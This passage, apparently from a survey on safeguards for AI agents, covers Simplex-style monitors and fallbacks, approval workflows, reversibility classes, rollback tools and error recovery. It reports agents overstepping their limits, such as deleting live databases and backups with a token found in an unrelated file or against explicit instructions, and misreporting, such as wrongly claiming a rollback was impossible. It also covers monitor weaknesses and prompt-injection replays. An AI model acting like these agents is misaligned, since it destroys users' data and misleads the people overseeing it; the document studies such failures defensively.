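| Trained network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane markings from the network | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both safety layers prevented every collision, and using the lane markings recovered most of the lost routes. Runs on those routes took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car could not finish with either safety layer, because the test ended once the car stopped. In another simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to the route planner, which steered around it in 29 of 39 runs.

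Standards for safety-critical software usually forbid the use of unverified information in a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues prove that a safety layer can borrow an unverified output without harm if that output and the component the layer protects against do not depend on each other. If only the obstacle detector fails, the borrowed lane markings remain correct and the guarantee holds. The proof does not cover a failure of both functions. Bansal and colleagues call the additional risk in that case marginal, but its size depends on numbers they do not specify. Suppose faulty lane markings cause unsafe driving 20 percent of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90 percent of the time, and faulty lane markings mislead the safety layer half the time. If both functions fail, the chance of unsafe driving is then 92 percent for the network alone, 20 percent with Perception Simplex, and 56 percent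 with the borrowed markings. Rain or low sun can degrade both functions at once because they use the same camera.

The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It would cover a stalled lorry on a motorway but not a child running into the street.

A monitor also detects only the kinds of failure engineers designed it to detect. Tsai and Hariri tested faulty driving commands on a standard Simplex design that watched for collisions. It detected none of the commands that would make the car skip a checkpoint or run out of fuel, so the car completed no more missions than it did without a safeguard.

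*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same pattern for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models. The models would describe the scene and suggest plans but never control the machine directly. A Simplex layer with a verified controller would make the final check. If the perception system cannot interpret a scene, it should report "unknown" to the monitor instead of passing on its best guess as a fact. The paper is a research agenda, and it lists the difficulty of writing specifications among the unsolved problems.

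Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, find similar requirements in recent guidance for aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight, including an independent check on every consequential action and a person with the authority to override. They may be reading the guidance generously, since the documents range from a proposed rule to research papers and the team's company has built a product on this pattern. But their main technical argument is sound. A model's confidence in its own output cannot serve as the independent check, because the model's blind spots affect both.

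### ReGuard, a fallback for language model agents

*ReGuard*, which Pandya and colleagues presented in October 2025, applies the Simplex pattern to language model agents. It replaces a dangerous action with a safer one, whereas most safeguards for these agents only block the action. ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that the researchers trained further in a simulator to estimate the safety value after each possible action. The monitor uses these estimates to detect danger, and the fallback picks the action with the highest estimate.

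In the main test, a language model steers a simulated car past obstacles towards a goal. At each step, the model reads a description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each candidate guard drive on its own.

| Guard | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, with the exact state of the simulator | 85.2% | 13.2% |
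| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the version that had exact information. Its lead over GPT-5 is less surprising given that ReGuard was trained on this task and GPT-5 was not. GPT-5 also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and stronger models have been released since. The result shows that a very small model can be a good fallback for one task after suitable training, but not that it would beat a current large model that had time to reason or was also trained on the task.

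GPT-5 also performed poorly as a monitor, rejecting 94 percent of the actions after which a good driver could still have kept the car safe. ReGuard rejected 1 percent of these actions, but it recognised only 56 percent of the actions after which its own fallback went on to fail. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimates how well its fallback can recover, which is the same mistake as assuming a 5 g pull-up from an aircraft that can manage only 3 g.

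They then used the guards to protect three other language models of increasing size. The guards stepped in only when the monitor detected danger. ReGuard gave the highest success rate for every model, without retraining. For comparison, they trained a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety filter, to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. This monitor could only stop the agent. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened, whereas a real moving car cannot stop instantly. With this monitor, the agents reached their goal no more often than they did without a guard.

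Adding a fallback to this monitor hardly helped, even though one of the fallbacks reached the goal in 81.9 percent of runs when it drove the whole way. The monitor detected a crash only one step ahead, when no steering could prevent it. A monitor and a fallback may therefore not work together when they are chosen separately.

In a second task, a shopping agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 before checkout by removing up to five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, and so did GPT-4o without any training for the task. Eight carts is a small sample, so the result mainly suggests that a large model may already be able to recover when the task is familiar.

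In a third task, ReGuard could only give advice to a simulated driver, which was another language model. Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard the correct action, so the test measured only how well ReGuard got the driver to follow it. The driver's success rose from 45 to 64 percent. With a driver instructed to follow only urgent advice, success rose from 26 to 42 percent, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write in capitals. The same training would also make wrong advice more persuasive.

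All three tasks are small simulations with an exact measure of failure. Training a similar fallback for a company's database agent would require a simulator that reproduces the database, the programs that use it and the effects of each change.

### Passing requests to a weaker model

When a monitor flags a request as possibly dangerous, a company that runs several models can also pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. The weaker model can still help most legitimate users, but it may lack the skill to write a working attack on a bank's servers, for example.

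Chow's rule can be extended to this choice. Suppose that refusing a legitimate request costs 1 unit and that answering it with the weaker model costs 0.2 units, because the answer is worse. If the request is dangerous, an answer does 1,000 units of harm from the strong model and 100 from the weak one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the costs of 1 and 0.2 apply to every request. If p is the probability that the request is dangerous, the expected costs are

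strong model: 1,000p  weak model: 0.2 + 100p  refusal: 1

The strong model is the best choice when p is below about 0.02 percent, the weak model when p is between 0.02 and 0.8 percent, and refusal when p is higher. Without the weak model, the company would have to refuse every request with p above 0.1 percent. The weak model therefore lets it help users when p is between 0.1 and 0.8 percent, and start taking precautions at 0.02 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

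The calculation depends on how much less harm the weaker model can do, which the company would have to measure. A weaker model is less able to cause harm on purpose, but it may make more mistakes and be easier to trick. It could therefore be more dangerous than the stronger model when giving medical advice or changing a database. With an agent, the company should also switch only when stopping does no harm, because the weaker model may be unable to finish or undo a half-completed task.

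### A person as the fallback

Designers often name a person as the fallback because a person can handle situations that no one foresaw. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the weaknesses of this plan in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can, so the operator is left with the tasks that were too hard to automate. Operators' skills decline without practice, yet they have to take over in abnormal conditions, when they need more skill than usual. They also need time to work out what state the process is in. Until something goes wrong, they have to watch a system that rarely fails, and Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. She concludes that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training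 its operators.

The rule for switching to a driver is the same as for switching to a fallback controller, but the reaction time is much longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between a request and the driver's response. The averages in individual experiments ranged from less than 1 second to about 20. At 30 m/s on a motorway, a car travels 81 m in 2.7 seconds and 600 m in 20. Most of these experiments used simulators, where participants knew a request might come, so a driver may well be slower after two uneventful hours.

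An average is also the wrong basis for a safety margin, because if a car gives every driver 2.7 seconds to take over, a large share will respond too late. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, participants took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A car therefore needs a second fallback that works without the driver. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a car must stop itself if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, normally after waiting at least 10 seconds.

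### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a human operator as its fallback. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car was travelling at about 19 m/s and that its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 m away. With the braking figures used above, the car could have stopped if it had begun to respond about 2.5 seconds before the impact. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

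The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard, so they had programmed a one-second delay in which the software could check the danger or the operator could take over. The car alerted the operator only after this delay, 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late for anyone to act.

The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down at a phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

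The car already had a simpler fallback, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while its own system was driving so that the two would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and by its own estimate the braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them. An attentive operator would have had several seconds to see the pedestrian, but the automatic brake would not have depended on the operator's attention. Uber had relied on a person to watch a system that nearly always works, which Bainbridge had described as a poor job for people.

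### Approving an agent's requests

A coding agent can ask a person for permission before it runs a command. The person does not need to react quickly, because the agent waits for an answer. But the person's attention is still limited, and a busy agent can send many requests an hour.

In a March 2026 post about automating these approvals, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of the agent's requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

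If 93 percent of the requests were harmless, a careful reviewer would approve the same share, so these numbers do not prove that people approve carelessly. The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching its progress instead of checking each step. A company could measure care more directly by mixing in requests that a reviewer should refuse and counting how many get approved. Still, a reviewer who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row is in much the same position as the operator in Tempe. Relying on interruptions also gives the person limited time to react, a problem that requiring approval avoids.

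Designers can make approval more effective by asking for it less often. Reading a file rarely needs a person's attention, but deleting customer records does. The request should state the effect, such as "this deletes 40,000 orders from the live database", because many people will not recognize it from the command alone. A refusal should also apply when the agent rephrases the request, or the agent may get approval by asking repeatedly.

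Designers also have to decide what the system does if nobody answers. For a deletion, the agent can wait until morning with little harm, but a driverless taxi at a dark junction soon needs a rule it can follow without a person.

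## Limit what an agent can damage and make its actions reversible

A person who approves an agent's commands will sometimes approve a bad one, and many commands run without anyone reading them. So designers of coding agents also have to decide how much damage one command can do and whether anyone can undo it. In two well-documented cases, nobody had made these decisions before the agent deleted a live database.

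### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction could make the deletion less likely, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database.

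PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, its coding agent deleted the live database and the backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026), the agent had run into mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which it assumed belonged only to the test environment. The evidence for that assumption is the agent's own explanation afterwards, which is less reliable than a log of its commands.

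The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that he had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete volumes (quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*). Some of his customers could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car. PocketOS had a usable backup from three months earlier, and Crane reconstructed later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* (Kamel, 2026) described the newer data as permanently lost. But Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, and Crane confirmed this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

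### Privileges and isolated copies

The easiest protection is to withhold every permission the task does not need. An agent that repairs a shop's checkout page may need to read the order table, but it does not need to delete tables or read customers' addresses. A separate database account limited to the necessary permissions can enforce this no matter what text reaches the model, in line with the NCSC's advice on prompt injection.

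Designers have to consider every credential the agent can reach, including those nobody meant to give it. Railway offers tokens that work only for one project or environment. But in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's report on the incident, Abdelwahab admits that the easiest option created a token with access to the whole account. An agent will find fewer usable credentials if tokens are short-lived and never written to disk.

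An agent can work on an isolated copy of the database, with the customers' names replaced, so that its mistakes don't affect the live one. A person or a separate program then applies the tested change to the live database. The agent's credentials must also be limited to the copy. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but its token also worked on the live one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case from July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. If the agent's credentials had worked only on a test copy, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

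### Rate limits, delays and backups

Rate limits restrict how much damage an agent can do before anyone notices. Suppose a coding agent rarely changes more than 5 customer records a minute, and the database blocks any changes beyond 20 a minute. If staff take 30 minutes to notice a fault, the agent can damage at most 600 records, even if the table holds 40,000. The limit has to count records instead of commands, because one command can empty a table. A daily spending limit similarly restricts the losses from an agent that rents cloud computers or buys advertising. Neither limit helps much when a single record is vital, such as the administrator's password.

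A delay gives people time to cancel a change. Railway kept a volume's data for 48 hours after someone deleted it in the web dashboard, but a deletion through the API, the interface for programs, was immediate and permanent. A Railway employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, whose volume had been deleted on 13 April. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to the API. But if an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the delay ends on Sunday evening, before most staff are back at work. The agent must also not have permission to shorten the delay.

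Backups protect against an agent only if its credentials cannot change them. According to Crane, PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, but he does not say which copy restored the data. A company can lose whatever it has recorded since its last backup, so with daily backups, up to 24 hours of orders may disappear. Staff should also practise restoring the data so that they do not have to rely on the agent to tell them whether it is possible.

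### Transactions and sagas

A transaction keeps an agent from leaving a database half changed. A single rollback command can discard the changes, but only until the program commits them and makes them permanent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a database tool for agents that commits each update before it reports back, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo.

Transactions work within one database, but an airline and a hotel will not both keep their records locked while an agent books a trip. For long tasks like this, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* in 1987. A saga splits the task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which commit separately, and pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ. If step T₄ fails, the software runs C₃, then C₂, then C₁, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if the last hotel on a trip is full,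 the software cancels the train, then the first hotel, then the flight.

A saga does not restore the exact earlier state. The airline may keep a fee, and another traveller may have missed the seat while the agent held it. A cancellation can also fail, so the software has to record which compensating actions are outstanding and retry them until they succeed.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to groups of language model agents. The system keeps a record outside the models of every completed action, its compensating action and the links between steps. Separate agents check each plan. In one test problem, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident at 1 pm triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which the driver left for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A permanent record of completed actions is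 meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

Chang and Geng claim that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also report that OpenAI's o1 found a plan that got everyone to the wedding on time. Their evidence is four worked scheduling problems from March 2025. They give no success rates, and no agent had to cancel a real booking.

### Undoing failed repairs in STRATUS

STRATUS combines checkpoints with undo for agents that repair cloud services. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measure how bad the state of a service is with a severity score:

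severity = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service guarantees + w₃ · unhealthy machines

Before a repair, the software records the system's state. One agent then runs at most 20 commands while no other agent may change anything. If severity is no higher after the repair than before it, the software keeps the repair. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one example, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while services restart and then lowers it to 11, so the software keeps the upgrade. A faulty update raises severity to 30, so the software undoes the update.

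Every command an agent runs needs a way to undo it. STRATUS, an agent that repairs cloud failures, refuses commands that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues prove that if undo restores the earlier state exactly, the failure is never more severe after a completed or reversed repair than it was at the start. On two sets of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS resolved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents using the same models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3).

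The guarantee covers only what the score measures. If a repair deletes old customer records without triggering an alert, severity stays the same and the software commits the deletion. Users are also affected between the checkpoint and the undo, when severity may reach 30. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, especially when an action affects outside systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a mapping study, found that the evidence for practices such as rollback in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than from real use.

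### Restored memory and repeated payments

Many agent programs let a user return the agent to an earlier checkpoint and try again. This usually restores the agent's memory (the text of its conversation and its record of what it has done). *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that software can always restore this memory by deleting the later text, but can restore the outside world only as far as the agent's actions can be undone.

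*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause a double payment. An agent sends $500 to Bob and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent, and the software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

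Banks normally prevent duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique reference and ignoring a second request with the same one. When retrying, an ordinary program repeats its request exactly, but a language model writes a new request with a new reference. Even when the model is set to always pick the most likely token, rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate, compared with none of the 10 runs without a restore. This is a small test with one model, but the difference is large and has a clear cause. They also found reports of related problems in each of 12 agent frameworks, none of which guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

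Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a permission it has already used. For example, a manager might issue a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. An employee could let the agent use it, restore the agent to the moment before it did, and tell it to delete another customer's data. In tests, this worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

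Zheng and colleagues propose a program, ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the record. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent gets the old reply and no second payment is made. If it differs, for instance by naming another recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The team has not yet built ACRFence, and the small model could misjudge a request or an attacker could manipulate it. A company can also have ordinary software derive the payment reference from the invoice number, so that a restored agent sends the same reference. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes another system, Crab, which gives a restored agent saved replies so that it does not repeat completed actions.

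Designers can also put irreversible steps as late as possible. An agent that writes, checks and revises a newsletter before sending it can accept almost any change until it sends it, but afterwards can only send a correction. Zhai and colleagues studied tasks in which the user changes a request halfway through. Their software returns to the point just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and cannot be exactly undone. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting over and wasted about one-fifteenth as many steps.

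### Five classes of reversibility

A designer has to know which actions cannot be undone to decide which ones need approval. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a value from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
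| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a table, which a later command can remove | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing someone's access rights | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or offsets the effect | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting can already restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because the company needed Railway's staff to recover the data. It also failed the third once rental companies could not find their bookings.

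A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it, so the software also examines the details of each request. It treats an unknown tool as R4. A company can move a file edit down to R1 by saving a copy first, provided the software confirms the copy before the edit, but it can never move a disclosure down to R1.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They rated 333 as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. By these draft labels, more than half of the tools that change anything are irreversible.

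These labels are drafts made with the help of AI. Sufi reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample included all 31 tools from the draft's R1 class, but the review put only 2 tools in that class. This suggests that the draft may overstate what can be undone exactly, although the review was not an independent check.

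### A replay of recorded agent runs

Waghmare and Sufi also applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did simulated office and customer service tasks. Of these runs, 949 included a prompt injection attack. The attack succeeded in 47, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. They then counted how often each rule would have required approval.

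| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 | 312 of 770 |
| Ask about every action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 | 118 of 770 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 | 119 of 770 |

The session guard follows the reversibility classes and also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the company has listed the destination as safe. This includes opening a web page, because the page's address can carry a stolen password to the attacker. The guard stopped the 11 additional attack actions only because it treated web visits this way. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, it stopped only 18 attack actions.

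The guard triggered only nine more questions than the rule for all changes, but both would have interrupted about 85 percent of the successful harmless runs. Stopping an action for approval helps only if the person refuses it. The replay involved no live users, so Waghmare and Sufi could not measure how people would have answered or how the agent would have continued after a refusal. They do not claim that the guard reduces harm in practice.

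### Refusing actions that have no inverse

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks such actions without asking anyone. It relies on handwritten entries that describe how each tool's effect can be reversed. Before the agent acts, the software searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores up to 1, depending on how confident the person who wrote the entry was. A step that only compensates for the effect loses points for what cannot be recovered, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. If the entries are fully certain, an agent could book a ticket with a cancellation loss of 0.1, which scores 0.9, but not one with a loss of 0.3.

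The team tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the average score by 0.11 to 0.18 points for the four weaker models but lowered it by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two strongest. Across all three kinds of task, it helped in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The largest loss was on the shop tasks, where gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A method adapted from SagaLLM scored about as low there, at 0.211.

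One plausible explanation is that a weak model often attempts the wrong action, so refusing it helps, while a strong model more often attempts what the customer wants. Customers sometimes want irreversible actions, such as a refund to a closed account or the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so POLAR may still be worthwhile where one mistake is very damaging.

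### What no rollback reaches

Some actions cannot be reversed, so designers have to withhold the information or tool an agent would need to take them, or require approval beforehand. A company can change a password that an agent has published, but it cannot make a published medical record private again. A message sent by mistake may already have led someone to sell shares or cancel an operation, and a correction will not reverse that. Software also cannot undo an injury from a robot arm.

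Rollback can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made an edit on behalf of a colleague, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's edit every time. One program restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent did, so it kept the colleague's edit but also left the agent's mistake in place. Another program merged the versions, which removed the mistake and kept the colleague's edit when the two were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person.

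Databases and code have the same problem. In one test, a colleague added a row to a table that the agent had created. Removing the table restored the database to exactly its earlier state but also deleted the colleague's row. In another test, a command that undoes the latest saved change to a program removed a colleague's change and left the agent's in place. A test of an undo function therefore has to check that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

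Undo can also depend on details a designer might never consider. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unfinished text in a plain form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text written in a more elaborate text editor.

### The cost in usefulness and approvals

Each of these limits makes an agent less useful. An agent without access to the live database cannot repair it during a night-time outage, and a delayed deletion does not free storage when a full disk is causing the fault. A company can partly avoid this problem by granting wider permissions for one task and withdrawing them afterwards, but someone then has to decide whether to approve each request.

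Making an agent's actions reversible can remove the need for some approvals. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's deletions is wrong and a person needs a minute to check one. If staff can undo a wrong deletion in 30 minutes, a check saves at most 0.03 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes. If a wrong deletion would destroy 1,000 hours of work, a perfect check saves 60 minutes on average, and even a reviewer who catches only one error in 20 saves 3 minutes. The company should require approval for the second kind of deletion and let the agent make the first kind on its own.

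In the replay, however, making more actions reversible hardly reduced the number of approval requests. When the researchers assumed that the software backed up private files before adding to them, only one of the 1,904 requests in harmless runs disappeared, because few of those requests concerned such files. Companies may avoid more requests by filling in the list of safe destinations for data, which was empty in the replay.

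Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames deletions like these on the tools, not the agents. He works for a company that makes database tools, but the PocketOS case supports him, since a narrower token or the dashboard's 48-hour delay would have protected the data from the same model. However, an agent can also misuse a tool it is allowed to use, despite Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot go rogue with Railway's predefined set of tools. If an agent's job includes writing to customers, narrow permissions and good backups will not stop it from sending one customer's address to another.

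## Recover from errors during a task

Backups and narrow permissions limit the damage from an error, but the agent still has to finish its task. An agent that works for hours has many chances to make an error. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and one bad step ruins the task, a 100-step task has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of success. If the system catches and undoes 90 percent of the errors, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.

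| Length of task | No recovery | 90% of errors undone | 99% of errors undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Recovery adds little to a 10-step task, but a 1,000-step task is almost impossible without it. The table does not include the time an undo takes or the good work that can be lost to a false alarm.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same calculation around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with probability s has about

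H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With p at 0.99, the model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 0.999 it has an even chance of finishing 693. The formula assumes that the model never corrects itself and that steps are independent, meaning that the chance of an error is the same on every step, whatever happened before.

### Errors that lead to more errors

To test the independence assumption, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, even though the scoring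 did not penalize later turns for earlier mistakes.

The conversation might have become too long, or the model's earlier mistakes might have caused later ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, except in very large models, which stayed almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, even in the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. A likely reason is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

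In these models, earlier errors make later ones more likely, so the formula overestimates the chance of success if p comes from the first few steps. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not show this effect. They were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Models not trained to reason this way did better when the software removed old turns from the conversation. Designers can use this easy remedy whenever a short description of the current state contains everything the next step needs.

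Adding numbers is much simpler than most work that companies give to agents. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs from more realistic tests. They estimate that 20 to 48 percent of those failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They admit that deciding which steps in such a run were correct is subjective.

### The four stages of recovery

To recover, a system has to notice the error, find where it began, restore a good state, and continue without repeating the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed at the first step. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

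The agent never noticed that anything was wrong. If it had, it would have needed to return to the point before it renamed the account, long before the waiting began. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back, and without a note about what had gone wrong, the agent might have renamed the account again.

Wang and colleagues then analysed 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language model agents work together. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection in which the agents mostly had to research answers to questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. In the Who&When runs, the median position of this error was 18% of the way through the run.

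| Stage | What happened in the failed runs |
|---|---|
| Notice | In 68 of 95 runs (72%), the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 of them. |
| Locate | In 37 of 88 runs, the error began before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive, by a median of 3 steps. |
| Restore | The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. |
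| Continue | Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, an instruction or a stopping rule that the agent would have followed again. |

In 60 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence (88 percent), an agent could see the evidence but no agent acted on it. In 41 of these runs no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond, they usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind the previous one, so the problem came back in another form.

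These results call for some caution because a language model, Claude, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators. In 59 percent of the Who&When runs, the step where Claude placed the start of the error was within one step of the one human reviewers had marked as decisive. Evidence against an error is also easier to recognise once the outcome is known. In addition, the model provider's content filter stopped about half of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, for a reason unrelated to the error, and the surrounding program printed a final answer that no agent had given.

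The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover. If an agent had removed an error completely, that error could not have caused the failure and would not be in the table. The finding that no response removed the faulty state is therefore partly due to how the team chose the errors. Agents evidently do repair some errors. In most of the 11 runs where Wang and colleagues placed the error later than the human reviewers did, the agent had repaired the earlier error and then failed because of another.

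The annotator thought that a separate judge that reads the evidence the agents overlooked could have caught the error in 74 percent of runs, and that a fixed statement of the task, written at the start, could have done so in 67 percent. Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards to test this. A judge also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agents.

### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

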